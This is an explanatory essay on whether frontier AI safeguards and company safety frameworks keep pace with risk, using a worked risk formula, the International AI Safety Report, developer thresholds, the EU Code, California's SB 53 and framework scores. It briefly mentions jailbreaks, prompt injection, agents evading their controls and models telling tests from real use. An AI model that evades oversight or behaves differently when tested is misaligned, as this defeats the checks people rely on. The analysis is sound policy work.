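# How to tell whether frontier AI risk management is keeping pace

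## What it means for safeguards to improve, to keep pace and to be adequate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at any given time. Currently these are the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents, where agents are systems that carry out long computer tasks with little human supervision. Frontier AI risk management means finding out what serious harm these systems could do and limiting it. The harms that get the most attention are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and agents that operate outside anyone's control. Developers do most of this work. Government institutes and outside researchers check parts of it, and a few laws, including in the European Union and California, now require some of it.

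Safeguards can get better every year while the danger grows faster. They can also improve faster than the danger grows for a while and still leave more risk than anyone would knowingly accept.

### Safeguards and safety frameworks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards work on the model itself. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that people rate highly. They can also attack their own model, collect the attacks that succeed and train the model to withstand them (adversarial training).

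Other safeguards are added around the finished model. Filters screen what users type and what the model answers. Monitors check the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A sandbox cuts an agent off from the internet or from most of a computer's files. Identity checks and account bans limit who can use a model. Watermarks and similar tracing tools mostly help investigators work out afterwards which system produced something, and prevent little by themselves.

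All of these safeguards can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and how safeguards can fail in languages that are rare in the training data. Developers therefore stack their safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. Suppose a first filter misses 20% of dangerous requests and a second misses a quarter of whatever reaches it. Together they miss 5%. That calculation holds only if a trick that beats the first filter is no more likely than any other to beat the second, and attackers have every reason to look for tricks that beat both. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer still defeated several layers together.

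Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lose most of the outer layers because people can run them on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitors. People can also retrain these models, and the developer can't recall them after release. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the Second Key Update cites studies that reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

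A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what findings trigger action and what it will then do. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Most frameworks rely on conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The ability that triggers these measures is called a capability threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out this kind of help, even though they had not shown that the models could provide it.

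A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer knows to start adding protection, but needs a risk threshold to judge how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

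### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The difference between the two is how much the safeguards reduce risk. Strong safeguards may make a model with very high inherent risk tolerable to run, while even a fairly weak model may be too risky to run without any.

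Marginal risk is measured against a different baseline, the world as it would be without this particular system. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model or from the internet, a new release adds little risk, even if its test results look alarming. This is a reasonable way to think about a single release, since withholding the model would do little to improve safety. It becomes misleading over a series of releases, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by a tenth, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, yet the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level.

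### Three comparisons and one formula

Safeguards are *improving* if they are better than they were at some earlier date. They are *keeping pace* if they improve at least as fast as growing capability and use increase the danger. They are *adequate* if the residual risk is below a stated limit. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A simple formula keeps them apart. For a given kind of harm, the expected number of harmful events in a year is

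$$E = N \times p \times f$$

where *N* is the number of attempts to cause that harm with the system's help, *p* is the chance that an unhindered model would make an attempt succeed, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The product of *N* and *p* is the inherent risk, counted in events. Multiplying by *f* gives the residual risk.

The figures in this example are invented, and so is the limit of 0.01 events a year, or one a century.

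| | Attempts (*N*) | Success if unhindered (*p*) | Safeguards fail (*f*) | Events without safeguards | Events with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Year 3 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |

Between year 1 and year 2, the developer cuts the failure rate of its safeguards from 20% to 5%, a fourfold improvement. Over the same period, attempts double and the model becomes five times as useful to an attacker, so the danger before safeguards grows tenfold. Expected events therefore rise from 0.2 to 0.5, which means the safeguards are falling behind even though they are improving.

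In year 3 the danger stays the same and the failure rate drops to 1%. Expected events fall to 0.1, lower than in either earlier year, so the safeguards have more than kept pace. They are still inadequate, because expected events are still ten times the limit. With ten unhindered successes a year, meeting the limit would require a failure rate of 0.1%, and if the danger grew tenfold again, it would require 0.01%.

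A rate of 0.5 events a year means that harm occurs about once every two years on average. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39% in year 2 and just under 10% in year 3, compared with 1% a year at the limit.

Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of one event a year, the developer would have been adequate in all three years, including the year in which it fell behind. A developer can therefore fall behind and still be adequate, or keep pace and still be inadequate, and nobody can settle adequacy by measuring safeguards alone. The limit should also reflect the severity of the event. A limit of one event a century might be too lax for an engineered pandemic and far too strict for a phishing email. Who should set such limits, and at what level, is a separate problem.

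People tend to underestimate growth in *p*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives one indication of how fast it might grow. It reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Task length is not the same as an attacker's chance of success, and no one has a good way to convert one into the other. Still, a safeguard team that halves its failure rate every year may not be gaining ground.

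### Where the formula can mislead

The formula helps separate claims, but it would be a mistake to trust a result calculated from three rough averages. One problem is that *f* depends on whether *N* counts single messages or determined attackers. The Second Key Update reports that sophisticated attackers using prompt injection, which feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, still succeed about half the time if they get ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, *f* would be under 7% for single messages and 97% for attackers who each make fifty tries.

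Averaging over different kinds of attackers causes a worse error. In year 2, for example, novices might make 1,900 of the 2,000 attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success if unhindered and a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards (these numbers are also invented). Experts make the other 100, with chances of 6.2% and 81%. The averages over all attempts are still 0.5% and 5%, as in the table, but the expected number of events is about 5 rather than 0.5, nearly all of it from the experts. People who can use dangerous help are probably also better at extracting it, so I expect such underestimates to be common in practice.

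The three factors also affect one another. Strong safeguards may discourage attempts or push them towards a rival's weaker model, which lowers *N* for one developer but does little to reduce the total risk. A published jailbreak, a method for getting round a model's refusals, raises *f* for everyone at once. When the danger comes from an AI agent's own conduct rather than from a malicious user, *N* has to count the times the agent tries to do something harmful, and *f* may rise with capability because a more capable agent may be better at evading its controls. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised this worry in September 2026 and considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. If they do not, a failure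 rate measured on this year's model can't be used to estimate the rate for next year's.

### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The broadest assessment of the state of safeguards is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

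In the Second Key Update of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that training against attacks had improved and that the developer-reported success rate of prompt injection had been falling slightly. They called the overall effectiveness of safeguards and frameworks uncertain, partly because of a lack of shared metrics for how safeguards perform over time. They also reported significant disagreement about whether current approaches are sufficient.

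The February 2026 report is blunter, concluding that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient" and listing this among the core findings on which contributors largely converged. According to the same paragraph, contributors differ over how far current safeguards "will prove adequate". The natural reading seems to be that they agree about the present and disagree about the future, which would make the two statements compatible. The press release, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, uses the word "fallible". This is a weaker claim, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand times is fallible but would be adequate in the invented example.

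The report's finding that safeguards are improving rests on measurements, but its finding that they are insufficient is a collective expert judgement, since the report sets no numerical limit on risk and does not estimate residual risk against one. Its evidence that attacks still succeed shows that *f* is well above zero, and high for some attackers. Concluding that the risk is too high also requires a view about *N*, *p* and severity, which the experts supply from their wider knowledge. That doesn't make the judgement wrong, but someone less worried about the danger could accept all the measurements and still disagree with it.

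Results from the UK AI Security Institute show the same gap. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a whole class of requests it is meant to refuse. Finding one took them minutes on an earlier model and several hours on a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. A 40-fold increase in effort does not mean a 40-fold drop in failures, because the extra hours will deter a casual user but may make hardly any difference to a skilled group with a week to spare.

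Nothing since then suggests that the verdict was too pessimistic. In a November 2026 letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. These assessments are not fully independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and the institute provides staff for the *International AI Safety Report*. Their agreement should therefore count for somewhat less than agreement among three separate findings would.

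### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide what to do while much of this is unknown. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Acting early has real drawbacks. Several existing rules single out models for closer management based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not capture. Safeguards have drawbacks too, since monitoring that bans suspicious accounts can also lock out safety researchers.

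Waiting to see whether harm occurs can mislead. In year 2 of the worked example, the expected number of events is fifty times the limit, yet the chance that the year passes without one is about 61%. A government could understandably, but wrongly, take that quiet year as reassurance. Observation also can't practically show that rare disasters are rare enough. To be 95% confident that events happen less than once a century, an observer would need about 300 years without one, with capability, use and safeguards all held constant, and frontier models change within months. For severe harms, the evidence therefore has to come from estimating the separate factors, using tests of models and safeguards and data from smaller incidents. People who demand a clean record of outcomes are in effect choosing to wait. With open-weight models, it may then be too late to act, because nobody can withdraw a model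 that turns out to be dangerous after its release.

Conditional commitments, like those in safety frameworks, partly solve this problem. A developer or a legislature can agree now on what it will do if a particular warning sign appears, and put off the expensive measures until it does. The three developers who strengthened their safeguards in 2025 went further by acting when they could not rule out the danger. But a conditional commitment works only if testing detects the warning sign, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

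## How much risk counts as acceptable

A developer that finds a warning sign in its tests and strengthens its safeguards has kept its conditional commitment, but it may not have done enough. Better testing can't settle whether it has, because that depends on how much risk is considered acceptable. Two assessors could agree that a model with its safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack and still disagree about whether to withdraw it.

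### Thresholds on ability and limits on harm

Most thresholds that developers publish are capability thresholds. In the formula *E* = *N* × *p* × *f*, they concern how much a model helps an attacker (*p*), and the safeguards they trigger are meant to lower the failure rate (*f*). Neither accounts for the number of attempts (*N*). If two developers crossed the same threshold and installed identical safeguards, but one had a million users and the other had 500 million, both would have followed their frameworks, though the second might face several hundred times as many attempts. A risk threshold limits the product of all three factors, so the second developer would need far better safeguards to meet it.

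Developers have a decent reason to prefer capability thresholds, since they can test a model's abilities before release, whereas any estimate of *E* depends on guesses about attackers. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using risk thresholds alongside capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it may impose, then use that limit to help choose which abilities call for stronger safeguards. It would make its everyday decisions by testing for those abilities. Outsiders could at least check how the company got from its risk limit to its capability thresholds.

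Few companies have defined how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 frameworks and scored each below 25% on this. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. They also point out that a written tolerance lets people see when standards slip.

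### Numerical limits in other industries

In aviation, US and European regulators require that any failure likely to destroy a large airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to their guidance, airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. In a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, a failure at that limit would destroy about one aircraft per century.

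Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Because this added risk is hard to calculate for a particular plant, the commission's staff use simpler targets, including less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Across the roughly 95 reactors in the United States, that rate would mean about one damaged core per century. These goals guide regulation but are not legal limits on each plant.

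Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set two boundaries for risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two boundaries, an employer may run the risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator also proposed a stricter test for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds one in 5,000.

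The phrase "reasonably practicable" got its accepted meaning from a 1949 English court case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may decline a measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, if 100 workers at a plant each run a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000, a new guard that halves the risk would prevent 0.1 deaths over 20 years. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes the guard worth about £100,000. If it costs £150,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer probably still has to install it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £5 million, the employer can decline. The law sets no exact ratio, and in practice most employers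 meet the duty by following recognised good practice.

This rule would require an AI developer to add a cheap, effective filter even if the residual risk were already under the limit. Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model falls just short has no duty to do more.

Developers can easily borrow a numerical risk limit from another industry, but showing that a frontier model meets it is much harder. Aviation regulators had decades of accident records, and aircraft designs change slowly. Frontier developers replace their models within months and have only a few years of records, which don't include the worst harms because those have not happened.

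### What the developers' thresholds leave open

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe much the same worry about biological weapons in different terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for such weapons. The lower one applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the "High" level, which applies to models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google DeepMind used reference scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how an attack might unfold, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

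| Developer | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Undefined terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | "meaningful" help |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm in a reference scenario | "severe scale" |

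These undefined terms can be read in very different ways. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The inherent risk would differ by a factor of 10,000 between those readings. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines probability with severity, but it gives no figure for either. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on how likely such harm may be.

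Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, is more specific. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In March 2025 Anthropic had described this threshold as substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It revised the wording in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, according to its changelog. The new wording may well be an improvement, but neither version is based on a risk threshold, so outsiders have no common scale for checking whether the threshold rose or fell.

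OpenAI is also revising its thresholds at an awkward time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described its Astra model as the first to reach "Critical", the framework's top level, in cybersecurity. A developer learns most about a danger as it gets close, so this is a sensible time to refine a threshold, but it is also when a stricter one would burden the developer most.

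Judgement can also favour caution, as it did in the precautionary decisions of 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains one of them. But such decisions are getting harder to check. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

One developer, Elon Musk's xAI, does publish a number. Its August 2025 risk management framework states that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in tests. This caps *f* but not *N* or *p*. In year 2 of the previous section's worked example, the safeguards failed at that same 5% rate, and expected events were fifty times the limit.

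### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of what its model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again.

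That duty is stronger than those in most voluntary frameworks because it makes the decision to proceed depend on an explicit finding. But the developer writes, defends and applies the criteria. The EU's AI Office can question the reasoning, but the Code contains no official figure to compare with the developer's.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The researcher Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is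 it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, adopted the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident.

The British disaster test also starts at fifty deaths, but it includes a probability, one in 5,000 per year, while SB 53 uses only the words "foreseeable and material". SB 53 therefore specifies which harms a developer must consider but not how likely those harms are allowed to be. The developer chooses its own thresholds and publishes them in a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking that framework can cost up to $1 million per violation. Unfortunately, this makes a vague promise safer to publish than a precise one.

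A company's definition of catastrophic risk can also differ from the law's. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt SB 53's definition and uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the California law but might not count under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic handles the legal thresholds in a separate compliance document. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers that document weaker and objects that it contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate governance framework for the California and EU rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026).

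Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, or how to count the combined risk from several developers. SB 53 does have one rule about marginal risk, which excludes dangers from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model that underlies chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, as evidence that its model's answer adds no danger.

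### The dispute over marginal risk

The case for measuring marginal risk is that withholding one model prevents little harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Withholding it also gives up the model's benefits and, if the developer's rivals are less careful, leaves them more of the market.

But every developer can make this argument at once. For example, five companies might offer models that are equally useful to attackers and together lead to 0.1 catastrophic events a year, ten times the limit in the earlier example. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other four, and the expected number of events would stay at 0.1. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the total risk exceeds the limit. Only joint action, or a rule that binds all five companies, would reduce the total.

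A rule that each developer be no worse than its rivals doesn't help either, because all of them could be dangerous and still meet it. This is why Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

The strength of the marginal argument depends partly on how many attackers would switch if one company withdrew. If half the attackers in the example gave up instead, the withdrawal would prevent 0.01 events a year, which equals the entire limit. The argument's strength also depends on the baseline. Casper estimates that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that mattered at a model's release may look pointless half a year later if the baseline is whatever is available at the time. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this drift. Anthropic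 likewise compares its threshold for novel weapons with a world with only the best models of 2023.

### How pause commitments became conditional

Developers have applied the marginal argument to their own promises. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The company never put a number on "acceptable". But it wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk would then be small.

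Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

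Anthropic still makes two commitments to delay, both in an appendix. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Both commitments apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that are linked to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model that crossed only the biological threshold would not trigger them. Neither would a close race against careless rivals, when a pause is hardest and perhaps most needed. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to pause.

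The policy puts some checks on the marginal argument. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. These rules make the argument visible but don't set a point at which it no longer justifies going ahead.

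Other developers had also attached conditions before Version 3.0. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built a comparison into its threshold that year by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

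According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, found that these four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that several of the reviewers were already seriously worried about advanced AI, but the text of Anthropic's policy supports their description of that company.

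The strongest objection to the change is that it damages trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that abandoning it will make future agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. Developers can escape the collective action problem only if they believe each other's promises, and they have little reason to hold back if a rival withdraws its promise when competition intensifies.

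The company's two main arguments are also in some tension. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt safer practices, especially when Anthropic is in the lead. If so, a unilateral pause might lead some rivals to pause too, rather than only letting them take the market. The company could reply that competitors will copy a safeguard that is easy to adopt, but not a delay that would set them back. That seems plausible, but nobody has much evidence on it.

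On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so a leading developer can slow down alone, at least briefly, without its share price falling. Amodei says only a few months often separate the leading US companies (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), which makes six weeks a meaningful delay. But we can learn little from it about a pause long enough to lose the lead. The delay was also voluntary, and Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough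 progress to end it.

### Whether to set a number, and who should set it

Supporters of numerical limits argue that every release already accepts some level of risk, and that writing the level down lets people examine it. Because numerical limits can be added together, a regulator could also set one for the whole industry and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided their risk budget among the ways an airliner can fail. That would deal with the example of the five companies, because each would have to stay within its share whatever the others did.

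The main argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate catastrophic AI risk well enough to apply them. If reasonable estimates for a model range from one in 100 to one in a million per year, nobody can tell whether it meets a limit of one in 10,000, and a developer will be tempted to choose the estimate that lets it proceed. The risk is also harder to estimate than in aviation, because attackers adapt and aircraft components don't. Anthropic raises a related concern about detailed requirements set in advance. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer must make.

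This objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out limits. A regulator could require the pessimistic end of the range to fall under the limit. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, giving it a reason to produce better evidence. Some cases would be clear despite the uncertainty. A model with estimates between one in 100 and one in 1,000 would fail a limit of one in 10,000 whichever estimate proved right. US nuclear regulators adopted their goals in 1986 even though the accident estimates of the time were very uncertain.

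Developers could also treat a number as a target and do just enough to meet it. The British scheme guards against this by requiring further reductions below the upper limit wherever they are reasonably practicable. It also takes benefits into account. A limit of zero risk would rule out help with legitimate virology, because a model that can provide it can probably also help with dangerous experiments, as Casper points out in the Harvard Gazette interview.

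Developers know their own models best, but they have the weakest claim to set the limit on acceptable risk. They profit from a loose limit, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither their customers nor their shareholders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the company writes that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Mathur reports that Amodei went further in his November essay, proposing that regulators be able to block training, internal use or release where they find the risk unacceptable. This would move the decision to a public body, which would need its own definition of "unacceptable".

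Agreeing on who should decide how much risk is acceptable would not settle how much to accept. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though not zero. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disputes that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. They disagree about both how large the risk will be and how much to accept, and a published limit would at least let people debate the two questions separately.

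Governments have a better claim than companies to set the limit on acceptable risk, since voters can remove them and they already set limits for other dangerous industries. But an engineered pandemic would spread across borders, and the people exposed to it in other countries would have had no say in the limit. A national regulator also can't enforce its share of a global risk limit on foreign developers, and no international body currently has the authority to divide such a limit among countries.

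## Judging company safety frameworks on paper and in practice

Until a public body sets a limit on catastrophic AI risk, outsiders mostly have to judge developers by their own safety frameworks. Anyone can read a framework and ask whether it contains the right commitments. Finding out whether the company keeps them is harder, because that usually requires access to its models, records and staff, and the company decides who gets it.

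### Scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has produced the most detailed reading of the frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework and had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and the Emirati company G42. Six others had made the same promise but had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

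Stelling and colleagues took risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power as their benchmark, divided it into 65 criteria and wrote a checklist for each. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a decent one with important gaps and 75% or more for a thorough one. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked everything for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can find the exact passage to dispute.

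Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Weights within the dimension | Median score | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, models of how harm could happen 40% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into measurable thresholds 65% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
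| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, continuous monitoring 50% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, board and other oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Multiplying the weights above a single criterion gives its share of the total score. Stating a risk tolerance in full, with a numerical probability and severity, is worth a third of 80% of 35% of 25%, or about 2.3% of the total. Involving external auditors is worth half of 20% of 25%, or 2.5%. A developer could therefore gain slightly more by promising external audits than by fully quantifying the risk it will accept.

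Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI, which set the test, discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and a company it advised would be expected to do well.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework matching the best company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They take this as evidence that most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers, particularly in governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median only 20%. Banks have long had board risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI developer can adopt them without new science. In risk analysis, however, even the combined framework scores only 39%, perhaps because nobody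 has yet worked out how to do it well.

The 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five frontier leaders has the highest score. G42 has the best-documented management risk committee, for instance, and NVIDIA is the one that commits to regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. It is easy for a company to promise to halt development if its models are nowhere near the point at which it would have to.

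The other 46 points are for things no company has properly written down. None expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. No company scores above 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk it doesn't already track. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, and the best frameworks mostly describe research directions or desired behaviour.

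### How far to trust the scores

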